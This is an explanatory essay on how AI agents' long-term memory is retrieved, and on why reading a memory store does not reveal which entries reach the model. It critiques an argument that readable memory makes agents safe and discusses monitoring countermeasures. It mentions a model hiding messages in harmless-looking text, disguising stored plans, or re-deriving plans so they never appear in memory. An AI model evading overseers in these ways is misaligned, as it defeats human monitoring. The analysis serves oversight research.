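# Why reading an AI agent's memory does not show which memories it acts on

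## How a stored memory reaches an agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a file system. Many agents have a long-term memory, which is text that the software saves during one task and can retrieve during a later one. All the saved text together is called the memory store, and each item that the software can retrieve separately is called an entry. Entries are mostly plain sentences, kept in files or a database that the agent's owner can open and read.

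The language model has no direct access to the memory store. Apart from what it learned in training, it works only from its prompt, the text that the surrounding software assembles before each step. A saved sentence can affect the agent's next action only if it is in that prompt.

Most designs keep an agent's stored memories outside the prompt and search them for entries to add to it. The search text is the query, and the entries added to the prompt are the surfaced entries. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, simulated a small town with 25 characters run by a language model. They gave two reasons against loading a character's whole record into the prompt: it could distract the model, and it did not fit. The second reason has weakened, since some models now accept one or two million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko (2026),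 in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, still see a need for separate memory, because models lose information in the middle of a long prompt, and because re-reading the whole history on every turn takes time and money that grow faster than the history does.

### Writing an entry and cutting it up

*MemFit* (Piehl and Ye, 2026) describes a memory system for conversational agents. In its example, a speaker called Lena says on 12 May 2023, "I adopted a golden retriever yesterday." Later, a user asks the agent when Lena adopted her dog.

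First, a rule or a model has to decide what to store. In MemFit, the developer's rule is to store every turn of the conversation word for word, with the date and the speaker's name in front, and never rewrite or delete it. If Lena later corrects herself, both statements stay, each with its own date. Other designs leave this decision to a language model. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) compares three ways of storing a conversation: raw pieces of three turns each, self-contained facts that a model extracts from each session, and a one-paragraph summary of each session. In the fact-extracting version, a model also judges whether a new fact should be added, should replace an older entry or is redundant. In every case the result is text that anyone can read, but it doesn't include what a model left out or overwrote.

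The software then cuts longer text into pieces that it searches and retrieves separately, which is called chunking. A developer writes the rule for this too. *Memory & Knowledge*, the documentation of a small agent project called AlexClaw, gives a typical one. The software splits anything above 2,000 characters, preferably at headings, function definitions or paragraph breaks and only as a last resort between sentences, and neighbouring pieces share about 200 characters. AlexClaw keeps the full entry for display but searches only the pieces, so a person who opens a long note sees a different unit from the one the search handles. A warning in the note's last paragraph may fall in a different piece from the instruction it qualifies, and the search can then return the instruction without the warning. Lena's remark is too short to be split, and MemFit generally avoids the problem by making each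 turn one entry. A person can inspect both the rule and the places where the cuts fall.

### Embeddings, cosine similarity and keyword scores

Next the software computes an embedding for each entry, which is a list of numbers that a trained model, the encoder, assigns to a text. According to OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, the distance between two embeddings measures how related the texts are, with small distances for closely related ones. Yuan and colleagues used an encoder that produces 1,536 numbers per text. The developer picks the encoder, but its training determined which texts it places close together. Anyone can print the 1,536 numbers for Lena's remark, but they have no labels and don't show why the remark lies near one question and far from another.

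The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, a score for how closely they point in the same direction. For a query q and an entry e, each a list of n numbers:

cos(q, e) = (q₁e₁ + q₂e₂ + … + qₙeₙ) / (|q| × |e|)

Here |q| is the length of q, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, and |e| is the length of e, computed the same way. The score ranges from −1 to 1 and is 1 when q and e point in the same direction.

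Suppose an encoder produced only two numbers per text, and suppose (the values are invented) that it put the question about Lena's dog at (3, 4), her remark about the golden retriever at (4, 3), and her remark about starting a new job at (5, 0). All three have length 5. The dog remark scores (3×4 + 4×3) / 25 = 0.96 and the job remark (3×5 + 4×0) / 25 = 0.60, so the dog remark ranks first. If the user instead asks what is new in Lena's life, and the encoder puts that question at (24, 7), which has length 25, the dog remark scores (24×4 + 7×3) / 125 = 0.936 and the job remark (24×5 + 7×0) / 125 = 0.96. The job remark now ranks first, although the stored text has not changed. If the software passes on only the best match, the model no longer receives the dog remark.

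The division is often unnecessary. OpenAI scales its embeddings to length 1, according to its *Embeddings FAQ*, so the sum of products is already the cosine. MemFit does the same and stacks the embeddings in a table with one row per entry, so a single matrix multiplication gives the cosine between the query and every entry.

Many systems keep a second index beside this table, for keywords. The standard scoring rule for it is BM25, which scores an entry by adding up a contribution from each word of the query. A word contributes more if it occurs often in the entry and if it is rare across the store, with a correction for long entries. BM25 uses no trained model, and a person could work out by hand which words earned an entry its score.

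Keyword scores and embeddings tend to fail on different material. Mem0, which sells memory software for agents, gives examples on its blog. A keyword search for "deploy command" misses a note containing "ship to production", while an embedding search for a product code such as ACME-7720 may miss a note about "the new Acme model". Lena's remark contains "golden retriever" but not "dog", so a keyword search can match little beyond her name, and the embedding has to connect the two terms. Hybrid retrieval combines both kinds of score.

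### From a question to a handful of entries

A memory store has to be searched before any results can be ranked, and the search needs a query. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) treats deciding when and why to search as a separate step before wording the query. Some software searches automatically when a message comes in. In other systems, a search runs only when the model's output calls a search tool, so an agent that never calls the tool gets nothing from the store, even if the store contains a close match.

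The wording of the query varies as much. MemFit searches with the user's exact question. In *Learning to Remember* (2026), the agent writes its own query, picks keyword or embedding search, and can change the number of results from the default of 20. In the pipeline in *Compute Allocation for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval Agents* (2026), a language model first expands the raw query with implied constraints and specialist terms. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes several variants of the query. It also describes designs that apply a fixed filter, such as a range of dates, before they compute any similarity, so an entry outside the range is never returned. The query and the filter are both text, and a person can read them if the software keeps a copy.

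The first ranking then narrows the store to a list of candidates. MemFit takes the 60 best entries by cosine similarity and the 60 best by BM25 and pools them. The two scores have no common scale, because BM25 has no upper limit, so the software rescales each one over the pool: the lowest candidate gets 0 and the highest gets 1. An entry's rescaled score thus depends partly on which other entries made the pool. The combined score is

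0.7 × (rescaled cosine) + 0.3 × (rescaled BM25)

with small bonuses on top, for instance 0.10 if the query names the person who spoke the entry.

The weights can change which of two memories ranks higher. Suppose Lena's remark has the highest cosine in the pool (1) but a low keyword score (0.2). With a weight of 0.7 on cosine and 0.3 on keywords, it gets 0.76, and the bonus for her name raises that to 0.86. Another entry, in which a friend asks when Lena's dog show starts, shares more words with the question. It has a keyword score of 1 and a cosine of 0.5, for a total of 0.65. If the two weights are swapped, Lena's remark falls to 0.54 and the other entry rises to 0.85. The developer chose the 0.7, which anyone can find in the settings, but the cosine it multiplies came from the encoder.

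With OpenSearch's *Hybrid Search Agentic Memory API*, a developer sets the two weights when searching an agent's memories, and the software rescales and averages the scores much as MemFit does. OpenClaw, which runs a personal agent, multiplies the combined score by a factor for the entry's age and another for its importance, then favours varied results over near-duplicates, according to its *Memory search* documentation page. Generative Agents had already added recency and importance to relevance in 2023.

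Later steps cannot use an entry that is missing from the candidate list. Piehl and Ye observe that their system fails on far more questions because the right turn never becomes a candidate than because it ranks too low. They add candidates in two ways. First, a language model writes short summaries of stretches of conversation in advance, and when a summary matches the query, the system adds the turns it describes. Second, the system runs another search with the 12 rarest words from the two top-ranked entries, which helps when an answer depends on two conversations held at different times.

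Many pipelines then call a re-ranker, a second model that reorders the candidates. MemFit uses a cross-encoder, a trained model that takes the query and one candidate as a single input and scores the pair. An embedding search cannot do this because the software computes each entry's embedding before the query arrives. The cross-encoder is slower per entry, so MemFit applies it only to the 50 best candidates and the extra ones from the widened pool. Its scores set the final order, so the 0.7 affects only which entries reach the re-ranker.

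A language model can also do the re-ranking. In Yuan and colleagues' hybrid design, the software pools the ten best entries by cosine similarity with the ten best by BM25, and a language model cuts the pool to five. Unlike a cross-encoder, a language model can write out reasons for its order, but those reasons may not be what produced the order.

The final step keeps only the k highest-ranked entries, called the top-k. The developer usually sets k, though the agent can sometimes change it. Yuan and colleagues use 5, and MemFit uses 10. These values are small compared with the number of stored entries. The test conversations that Yuan and colleagues used run to about 600 turns each. Dividing one into three-turn pieces gives about 200 entries, of which five, or 2.5%, reach the model for any one question. The sixth-ranked entry is left out even if its score is only slightly below the fifth's.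 MemFit also includes the turns immediately before and after each one it retrieves, so a turn ranked below the cutoff can still reach the model.

Finally, the software writes the surfaced entries into the prompt. MemFit puts them in date order, stamps each with the date of its conversation, and replaces relative dates with absolute ones, so Lena's "yesterday" becomes 11 May 2023. Because the entries are in date order, the prompt does not show how they ranked. The model receives the same words whether Lena's remark ranked first by a wide margin or barely made tenth place.

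### Files that load whole

An agent can also load stored text without a search. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, loads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions, in full at the start of a session unless the file exceeds 4 MiB. It also loads the first 200 lines or 25KB, whichever limit comes first, of MEMORY.md, the index of notes the agent has written for itself. More detailed notes are in separate files, which the agent opens with ordinary file tools when it chooses to. The automatic loading does not use similarity scores, so a person who knows the size limits can read the same text from these files that the model receives.

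OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes a curated MEMORY.md that loads at the start of a session and daily notes that the agent mostly has to search for. If MEMORY.md outgrows its budget, the software leaves the file on disk intact and shortens the copy in the prompt, so someone reading the file may see lines that the agent did not get. This mismatch is easy to check, because OpenClaw has commands that show the sizes of the file and the copy, and whether the copy was shortened.

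### What is text and what is a score

A searched store is harder to check in this way. The entries and the query are text, and a developer can save the surfaced entries on their way into the prompt. But the link between a query and the entries it surfaces is a set of scores. Anyone can trace BM25 scores to shared words, and the weights, filters, bonuses and value of k are visible in the code. The cosine similarities and re-ranker scores are numbers produced by trained models, with no text that gives a reason for them. Someone who knew every setting in MemFit and had read the whole store would still have to run the encoder and the re-ranker to find out whether Lena's remark surfaces for a given question, and the run would show this only for that wording of the question.

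## The case for readable memory as a safety advantage, and the gap in it

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) argues that AI agents with plain-text memory are much safer than other AI systems, because people can learn what an agent wants and plans by reading the sentences it has stored. The paper is concerned with the chance that people would lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future AI that could carry out complex long-term plans towards a wide range of goals.

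### From stored sentences to predicted conduct

Their first premise is that the software uses a language model for most of its processing and keeps one or more files of sentences that play the roles of the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations. The second premise is that the software gives the sentences these roles by determining what the model does with them. The agent observes its surroundings, the model summarises what it observed, and the software files the summary among the beliefs. The model then forms a plan from the stored beliefs and desires.

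If both premises hold, anyone can look up an agent's goal and plan. People can also explain and predict its conduct from its beliefs and desires, much as they do with one another. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that the agent acts for reasons people can follow. They expect that if someone asked GPT-4, the strongest model they discuss, to list the pros and cons of a plan, the list would match the changes GPT-4 would make to the plan if circumstances changed. They give no measurements for this.

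They don't claim that anyone can read the language model itself. To them, its artificial neurons are as opaque as the neurons in a brain, but they point out that people explain a friend's behaviour without knowing anything about the friend's neurons.

Much of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's conclusion depends on people being able to read an agent's memory store. They start from Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 estimates, which put the chance of a catastrophe through loss of control at about 10% if AGI arrives. That figure includes a 40% chance that an AI's attempts to gain power would grow until they disempowered humanity. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini lower this factor because, they argue, agents that store their plans in ordinary language are easier to detect and disable. In their main numerical illustration, it falls from 40% to 4%, and the overall risk falls from 10% to 0.05%. The detection step accounts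 for a factor of ten in that 200-fold reduction. In a more cautious version, they halve the 40% factor, and the overall risk comes out at 1.9%. They offer both sets of numbers only to make the argument concrete.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also use readability to answer the worry that a language model with its own aims might write plans that secretly serve them. They reply that running the agent does not change the model's weights, the numbers set in training, so the model could pursue a long-term plan only by leaving information in the agent's memory, where it "would not be secret". They also say that the model has no information that its outputs drive an agent. This is no longer true of products such as Claude Code, in which the model writes notes for its own later sessions, so their reply now depends mainly on people being able to read the notes.

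Later writers on AI safety have largely continued to prefer text. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, the first of a series of 2026 posts on agents that keep learning after release, counts memories in ordinary language as a benefit because they give monitors one more thing to check. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025) deals with bad values that spread from one running copy of a model to others through shared memory. One of its countermeasures is to keep the memory in text, which is easier to audit. It cautions that text may perform worse than other formats and that a model may find it easy to hide a message in harmless-looking sentences.

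### Stored words and their roles

When Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted their paper on an online forum, one reader objected to the premise that the software determines the role of each sentence. The reader's example was BabyAGI, an early agent program that keeps a list of tasks in text. If a programmer wrapped the list in a function that stored the opposite of every task and reversed it again when the agent read it, the agent would work as before, but anyone who read the stored list would get every task backwards. The reader agreed that stored English usually means what it appears to mean, and objected only to the claim that it always does.

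The authors replied that each agent's software fixes the role of its text in some way, though not the same way for every agent, and that a person who knows the software can work out how to translate the text. In the reversed BabyAGI, the entry "Do not write a poem about existential risk" amounts to a plan to write one, and a reader who knows about the reversal reads it correctly. The authors also agreed that their claims about the safety of such agents would need testing.

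The reply works against the reversed list, but it requires the reader to know the surrounding program as well as the text. It covers only what each sentence means once the model receives it, whereas the software in the main example also decides which sentences the model receives.

### What the Smallville agents receive

That example is Smallville, the town in Generative Agents. Each character has a memory stream, a running list in plain sentences of everything it has observed, concluded or planned. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report that this list is too long to use all at once, and that the agents rate their memories for importance and pick out the relevant ones. But when they argue that the agents are interpretable, they refer to the sentences in memory and don't mention how the agents select among them.

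In the selection that Park and colleagues describe, the software scores every entry by

score = recency + importance + relevance

after rescaling each of the three to run from 0 to 1. Relevance is cosine similarity to a query drawn from the character's current situation. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when the software creates the entry, with 2 for cleaning up a room and 8 for asking a crush out on a date. Recency shrinks by half a percent for every hour of game time since the software last retrieved the entry. So an entry that surfaced this morning has an advantage over one that last surfaced days ago, whatever the two sentences say. The advantage comes from a timestamp, and someone who reads only the sentences will miss it.

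The characters' goals go through the same procedure. Each character starts with a one-paragraph description, which the software splits at the semicolons into separate entries. Isabella Rodriguez's intention to hold a Valentine's Day party also went into her memory at the start. Some prompts include a summary description of the character, so a goal can reach the model by more than one route. In the memory stream, though, a goal competes for a place in the prompt with records of ordinary events, such as eating breakfast.

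Two interviews show how reading an agent's memory can mislead. Rajiv Patel had heard that Sam Moore was running for mayor, but when asked about the election, he said he hadn't been following it closely. Tom Moreno had heard about Isabella's party, but when asked about it, he was unsure whether there was one. He added that if it took place, he had to discuss the election with Isabella there. Park and colleagues explain that Tom's software retrieved the entry about the planned discussion but not the one about the party itself. Someone who had read both agents' memory streams would have expected Rajiv to know about the election and Tom to know about the party.

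These are two anecdotes from an early system that ran on GPT-3.5, and the characters remember well in most of the examples Park and colleagues give. The researchers did not directly test whether reading a stream lets a person predict a character's answers. In the closest comparison, paid workers watched a replay of a character's life, inspected its memory stream and wrote answers in its voice. Judges ranked those answers against the character's own for believability, but nobody measured how often the workers' answers matched the character's.

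According to Sheverev and colleagues, most retrieval-based memory systems still use Smallville's scoring scheme to select entries.

### Behaviour depends on R(M, q)

A little notation makes the gap exact. Let M be the memory store, q a query, and R(M, q) the set of entries that surface from M for q. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) uses similar notation for agents of the Smallville type: at each time step an agent forms a query that depends on its situation and retrieves a small subset of its memory bank. Here R stands for the whole ranking procedure, with its encoder, weights, filters, clock and value of k held fixed. Let c be everything else in the prompt, such as the instructions and the current task. Then

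action = F(c, R(M, q))

where F is the language model. F may involve chance, in which case it gives each possible action a probability.

M affects the action only through R(M, q). The same store can therefore produce different behaviour under two queries, even if the rest of the prompt is the same, because R retrieves different entries. Two stores can also produce the same behaviour even though a reader would find an important difference between them. If they differ by a single entry that R does not retrieve for q, the model receives identical prompts. Even someone who understands F perfectly cannot predict the action from M alone, because M alone does not determine R(M, q).

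Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini infer the action from M. This gap does not arise when R(M, q) = M, which happens when the store is small enough for every entry to be retrieved, or when the software loads a whole file, as Claude Code does with a CLAUDE.md of ordinary size. The inference gets weaker as the store grows and a smaller share of it is retrieved.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's reply on the forum could perhaps be extended to cover the selection of entries, since the ranking rule is part of the software and a person who knows the software can run it to see which entries come up. But that person needs a query to run, and the store doesn't contain the agent's future queries. The rule also includes the encoder, which is itself a neural network. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that such networks are opaque, but they place the opacity inside the language model, after it has received the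 beliefs and desires. In a searched store, a second opaque network helps determine which beliefs and desires the model receives.

A better defence is that people also fail to act on things they know. A woman who knows that her neighbour is allergic to nuts may still bake him an almond cake because the allergy did not come to mind. Her friends would say she forgot, and would not conclude that her beliefs are unreadable. The same explanation fits Tom and the party, but it is only available after the event. Someone who knew everything the woman believed could not have told from this whether she would remember the allergy while choosing a recipe, and overseers of an agent usually want to know such things beforehand.

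*Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a later post in the 2026 series, lists storage, retrieval and usage among the ways an agent's memory can be more or less interpretable. Memories may be stored as sentences or as lists of numbers. The agent may find them by a clear method or by a "hard-to-interpret search over the embedding space". The model may then reason openly about a retrieved memory or act on it without mentioning it. An agent that uses embedding search on a store of plain sentences does well on storage but badly on retrieval. The post favors future agents that resemble Claude Code, with memories in ordinary language that people can edit in any way they want.

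### What could surface, what did, and what will

Whether a readable store is enough depends on what an overseer wants to know. Reading the store can rule out what the agent might retrieve, because R(M, q) contains only entries from M. If no entry tells the agent to hide payments from its owner, no search of that store can return such an instruction. This holds for any encoder, weights or value of k, and for queries that nobody has thought of. A deleted entry cannot be retrieved either. In Smallville, when the model draws a general conclusion from several entries, the software saves the conclusion with pointers to those entries, so a person who deletes a false observation can look for the conclusions that rest on it.

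A memory held in the model's weights offers no comparable guarantee, because it has no separate sentences to look through. The ranking step does not reduce this advantage of text.

The guarantee covers only this one store at the time of reading, and the agent may write to it again an hour later. It does not cover text from other sources, such as web pages and tool results, or tendencies the model acquired in training. Another participant in the forum discussion pointed out that a model could avoid storing a plan and work it out afresh whenever a similar prompt came up. The reader also has to recognise a dangerous entry, which is harder if a model has disguised it or the store has become a jumble. AAIF's *Agent memory*, a 2026 guide to memory designs, warns that a memory file can gradually fill with old decisions, debugging notes, duplicated facts and guesses alongside current guidance. The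 text stays readable, but where two entries conflict, reading them does not show which one the agent will follow.

The memories that surfaced on a particular occasion form a short list of sentences, which a person can read as easily as the store if the software saved it. Without that record, people have to infer what surfaced from the system's behaviour. Commenters did this with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, under a post by Seth Herd, a researcher who writes on AI alignment. One of them, Gwern, concluded that ChatGPT was searching for snippets of old conversations. Users reported that it either recalled something from another session or did not, with nothing in between, and that it seemed to draw on only a few sessions at a time. Gwern would have expected vaguer recall, with traces of all recent sessions, if OpenAI had instead trained the model on each user's conversations.

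Confusing the memories an agent could retrieve with those it did retrieve can distort a measurement. Park and colleagues wanted to know how far the news of Sam's candidacy had spread, so after two days of game time they asked all 25 characters who was running for mayor. Eight knew, up from one at the start. To rule out invention, the researchers searched the memory stream of every character who claimed to know and found the conversation where it had learned the news. They describe no such check for the characters who said they didn't know. Rajiv's interview shows that a character can have the entry in memory and still answer as though it did not, so more than eight may have heard the news.

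Reading the store doesn't show which memories a future query will retrieve, for the reason given in the notation. A complete record of past retrievals doesn't show this either, because it covers only past queries. The agent or its software will write the next query in circumstances that don't exist yet. By then the store may have changed, and newer entries may be retrieved instead of older ones. An overseer can run likely queries, which gives evidence about similar queries but no guarantee about the rest.

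Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini need an answer to this last question to support their claim about predicting an agent's behaviour. The gap does less damage to their hope of detecting dangerous plans, because a person or a program can search the whole store for sentences about gaining power without knowing when the agent would retrieve them.

### When a rule stays in the store

Suppose an agent pays a small firm's bills, and its memory contains the entry "Ask Priya before paying a supplier for the first time." An invoice arrives from a new printing company, and the software searches the memory using the invoice's text. Entries about printing, earlier invoices and payment dates may all match that text more closely than the rule about Priya does. If they take up all the space for retrieved entries, the rule doesn't reach the model, and the agent pays the bill. An auditor who read the memory the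 day before would have found the rule and might have reported that the agent asks before paying new suppliers.

A missing rule is harder to notice than a missing fact, which often shows. Tom's uncertainty about the party was plain in his answer, and a user who gets a wrong date can correct it. When a rule is missing, the payment looks like any other, and the agent's written reasoning contains no sign that it set a rule aside, because the model never received one.

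Reading an agent's full memory store can also make the agent look safer than it is. Overestimating the influence of a harmful entry is a cautious mistake, since the auditor can delete the entry even if it would rarely have surfaced. But the auditor may also count on a protective entry that is absent when the agent needs it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest shaping agents with constraints in ordinary language, such as "Do not harm humans". Such a constraint works only on the steps where the model has it in the prompt.

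Some memory entries that affect an agent's goals don't look like rules. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that a new belief can change what an agent's goals amount to in practice. In his example, an agent that values being helpful, harmless and honest to people concludes that "people" includes some animals or AIs, and stores that conclusion. Its stated values stay the same, but it now applies them very differently. If the software has to find that belief by search, the belief affects the agent only when the search retrieves it. The agent could then behave as its developers intended in every test where the search didn't retrieve the belief, and an auditor looking for goals could dismiss the entry as a remark about the meaning of a word.

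Two of the countermeasures that Redwood Research proposes examine how agents use stored memories, not just what the memories say. One tracks how often agents refer to a memory, and the other looks for memories that change their behavior. Both would help with Herd's case, where one belief has a large effect. They would help less with Priya's rule, because an entry that is never retrieved has no references to count and no effect to detect. To find the problem, an overseer would have to start from the rule and ask why the agent didn't retrieve it during payments.

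Developers can avoid the problem for rules they know in advance by putting them in text that the software loads in full. AAIF recommends keeping approved instructions apart from lasting information and from temporary working notes, so that people can still see what the agent carries forward. But an agent with long-term memory also picks up rules while it works. If Priya mentions in passing that she wants to see new suppliers first, and the software saves her remark among thousands of other entries, the agent sees the rule only when a search retrieves it, until someone moves it into the text that loads in full.

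## Theory: what a ranking rule determines and what it hides

The rule about Priya did not appear in the payment agent's prompt because other entries scored higher. A store of five entries ranked with Smallville's scoring rule is enough to show how this happens and how small a change can cause it.

### Five memories and two requests

In its general form, the Smallville rule gives each of its three parts a weight:

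score = w₁ × recency + w₂ × importance + w₃ × relevance

The software rescales each value to a range from 0 to 1 by min-max scaling, which subtracts the lowest value in the store and divides by the difference between the highest and the lowest. Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1.

Suppose an agent maintains a company's computers. Its memory store has five entries, and the software passes on the two that rank highest (k = 2). The table gives each entry's recency, importance and relevance after rescaling. The example and its numbers are invented.

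| Entry | Recency | Importance | Relevance to "delete old files from the shared drive" | Score | Relevance to "host 7 disk is full, fix it" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Dana before deleting anything on the shared drive | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Clearing old logs fixed host 7 last time | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Management praised the fast recovery | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
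| Backups run at 02:00 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Lunch moved to noon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

When someone asks the agent to delete old files, the Dana rule ranks first and the note about clearing logs ranks second, so the agent receives the rule. When someone asks it to fix host 7, the agent receives the log note and the praise from management. The Dana rule ranks fourth, behind the backup schedule, so the agent doesn't receive it. But deleting files is an obvious way to fix a full disk, and the agent's prompt now includes a note about a deletion that worked and praise for speed.

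The weights matter as much as the query. If the developer doubles the weight on recency, the request to delete files no longer retrieves the Dana rule either. The rule still scores 2.0, but the log note rises to 2.8 and the praise to 2.1. The rule drops out once the weight passes about 1.86, a threshold that can't be found from the text of the five entries.

### How an entry's rank depends on the other entries

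The Dana rule lost its place because doubling the weight raised two other scores above it, while its own score stayed the same. A top-k cut retrieves an entry if fewer than k others score higher, whatever its own score is.

Min-max scaling also makes a memory's score depend on the other stored memories. Suppose the raw importance ratings behind the table were 6 for the Dana rule, 4 for the praise, 3 for the log note, 2 for the backups and 1 for lunch. Minutes after the lunch note, the software saves "Signed the lease on the new office", with a rating of 10. The lease has nothing to do with files, so its relevance to the deletion request is 0, but it gets 1 for recency and 1 for importance, a total of 2.0. The new maximum lowers the Dana rule's importance from 1 to (6 − 1) / (10 − 1) = 0.56 and the log note's from 0.4 to 0.22. Their totals are now 1.56 and 1.72. The agent receives the lease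 and the log note, although the Dana rule is still the best match for the request. If the rule had kept its importance of 1, it would have tied with the lease for first place.

The order of the requests matters too, because Smallville's software counts recency from the last time it retrieved an entry. In the original store, the host 7 request doesn't retrieve the Dana rule. If the request to delete files comes first, the software retrieves the rule for that request, which raises the rule's recency from 0 to 1. The rule then scores 2.2 on the host 7 request, while the praise scores at most 1.7, so the agent sees the rule. An auditor's result would therefore depend on which request they tested first.

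Some entries may never reach the prompt, whatever the query. If the original store also held an old, trivial note, "The spare key is at reception", with 0 for both recency and importance, that note's score could not exceed 1.0 even for a query that repeated its exact words. The log note and the praise each score 1.3 before relevance is added, so with k = 2 no query would retrieve the note about the key. Waiting would not change this, because every entry's raw recency shrinks by the same factor each hour and min-max scaling cancels a common factor.

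A person can find such an entry by arithmetic, without running the encoder, which is an advantage of a simple scoring rule. But they need every other entry's timestamp and rating to do so.

### The region of exposing queries

Many systems rank entries by similarity alone, either throughout or only to pick the first list of candidates. An entry's exposing queries are those that put it in the top k results. Under pure cosine similarity, the embeddings of these queries all lie in a region around the entry, and the other entries determine the region's boundaries.

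If each text's embedding has only two numbers, it can be drawn as a direction on a compass. Suppose four entries point north, east, south and west. With k = 1, the north entry is retrieved for every query that points between north-west and north-east, a range of 90 degrees. If the software saves a fifth entry that points north-east, that range shrinks to 67.5 degrees, because queries between north-north-east and north-east are now closer to the fifth entry. With only the original four entries and k = 2, the north entry is retrieved for every query in the half-circle from west through north to east.

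Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the same geometry holds. An entry e outranks an entry f for a query q when

q · (e − f) > 0

where the dot stands for the same sum of products as in the cosine formula. For each f, this condition cuts the space of queries in two along a flat boundary. With k = 1 and a store of 1,000 entries, the region for e is whatever lies on the right side of all 999 boundaries. With a larger k, it is the set of queries for which e loses fewer than k of the comparisons. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, connect this to an old object in geometry, the order-k Voronoi diagram, which divides a space by the k points nearest to each place in it. Each region corresponds to one set of entries that a search can return. They add that mathematicians find it notoriously hard to pin down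 how many such regions there are.

Adding recency and importance to the score moves the boundaries. The Dana rule scores 1.0 on recency and importance combined, while the log note and the praise each score 1.3. The rule is therefore retrieved only if its relevance exceeds that of at least one of them by more than 0.3.

If entries have length 1, as OpenAI's embeddings do, then under pure similarity the region is almost never empty. A query vector identical to the entry's own embedding gives a cosine of 1, the maximum, and only exact duplicates can tie with it. An overseer, though, cares about the queries an agent would write, and an agent without the Dana rule in its prompt is unlikely to write one in the rule's own words. Someone with the encoder and the store can compute the region's boundaries exactly, but they are conditions on 1,536 unlabelled numbers and don't translate into descriptions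 such as "requests about disks" or "requests about the shared drive". Finding text whose embedding falls inside the region requires a separate search.

### Approximate search blurs the edges

All this assumes that the software calculates every score exactly, which takes little compute for a few thousand entries. Larger stores often use approximate search, which compares the query with only some of the entries, rounds the embeddings (quantization), or both. Skipping entries can make the search miss one even when the query is well inside that entry's region. Quantization mostly changes results near the edges of regions.

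*Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers* (2026) models the effect of rounding, which adds a small error to each score. If the software rounds entries to steps of size s₁ and the query to steps of size s₂, the error has a standard deviation of √((s₁² + s₂²) / 12). The best match stays on top if its lead over the runner-up is larger than the error. In the paper's tests on a collection of scientific texts cut into chunks, rounding to 4 bits per number, which allows 16 different values, left the top result unchanged for 94% of queries with the encoder BGE and 96% with Arctic. At 3 bits, the figures fell to 87% and 92%.

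Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026), in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, rounded the numbers inside the encoder itself, a common way to reduce the computing resources a model needs. The top result changed for 14% to 46% of queries, even in models that kept their classification accuracy. They also show that the top result is certain to stay the same only if its lead exceeds twice the largest rounding error, since rounding may lower its score by that much and raise the second result's score by as much. Few search queries have a lead that wide, because training never pushes the best entry's score well above the second best's.

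For a top-k list, the lead that matters is that of the entry in place k over the next entry. This lead is zero when the query lies on the boundary of a region and small when it lies nearby, so an entry near the cutoff can appear in the results of an exact calculation but not in those of the live system, or vice versa. *Block-Sphere Vector Quantization* (2026) finds that short lists, which agents' memories typically use, are affected most because small errors are enough to reorder the leading candidates. Zhou and colleagues point out that the lead can be measured for each query, without knowing the right answer, to check whether rounding might have changed the result.

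### Sets of entries that no query returns

An overseer may need the same query to retrieve two entries, such as both the Dana rule and the log note when host 7 is full. A ranking rule can retrieve each entry for some query but never both for the same one.

Suppose an agent's memory has four entries, pointing north, east, south and west, and each query retrieves the closest two (k = 2). The north and south entries never surface together, because every query is closer to east or west than to one of them. Wherever the encoder places the four entries on the circle, the two closest to a query are always neighbours, so only four of the six possible pairs can surface. An auditor who tested one entry at a time would find a query that retrieves each entry and would miss the pairs that never surface. If the west entry is removed, a query pointing west retrieves north and south together.

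Weller and colleagues study the same limit for any number of dimensions (numbers per embedding). Their first version of the argument used sign-rank, which is defined for a table with a row for each possible question and a column for each entry. A cell holds a plus if the search should return that entry for that question, and a minus if it shouldn't. Each question and each entry gets a list of d numbers, and each cell gets a score, found by multiplying its question's list and its entry's list number by number and adding the products. The sign-rank is the smallest d for which some choice of lists makes the score positive in every plus cell and negative in every minus cell. The embedding dimension a search needs is either the sign-rank or one less.

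This limit turned out to be weak. Alon, Frankl and Rödl showed in 1985 that the sign-rank is small whenever each row has few pluses, no matter how many columns there are. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) give an upper bound of 2k + 1. In theory, five dimensions are therefore enough to make every pair (k = 2) retrievable from a store of any size. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, also find that the required dimension grows with k and not with the size of the store.

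The problem with these arrangements is that the right entries win by very little. For a store of 1,000 entries and k = 5, the gap that Bangachev and colleagues can guarantee for the smallest arrangement is below 10⁻³³, too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to register. Weller and colleagues now put the sign-rank argument in an appendix and lead with a theorem that requires a usable gap. For every set of k entries, some query must score all k at least 2γ above every other entry, where γ is the margin.

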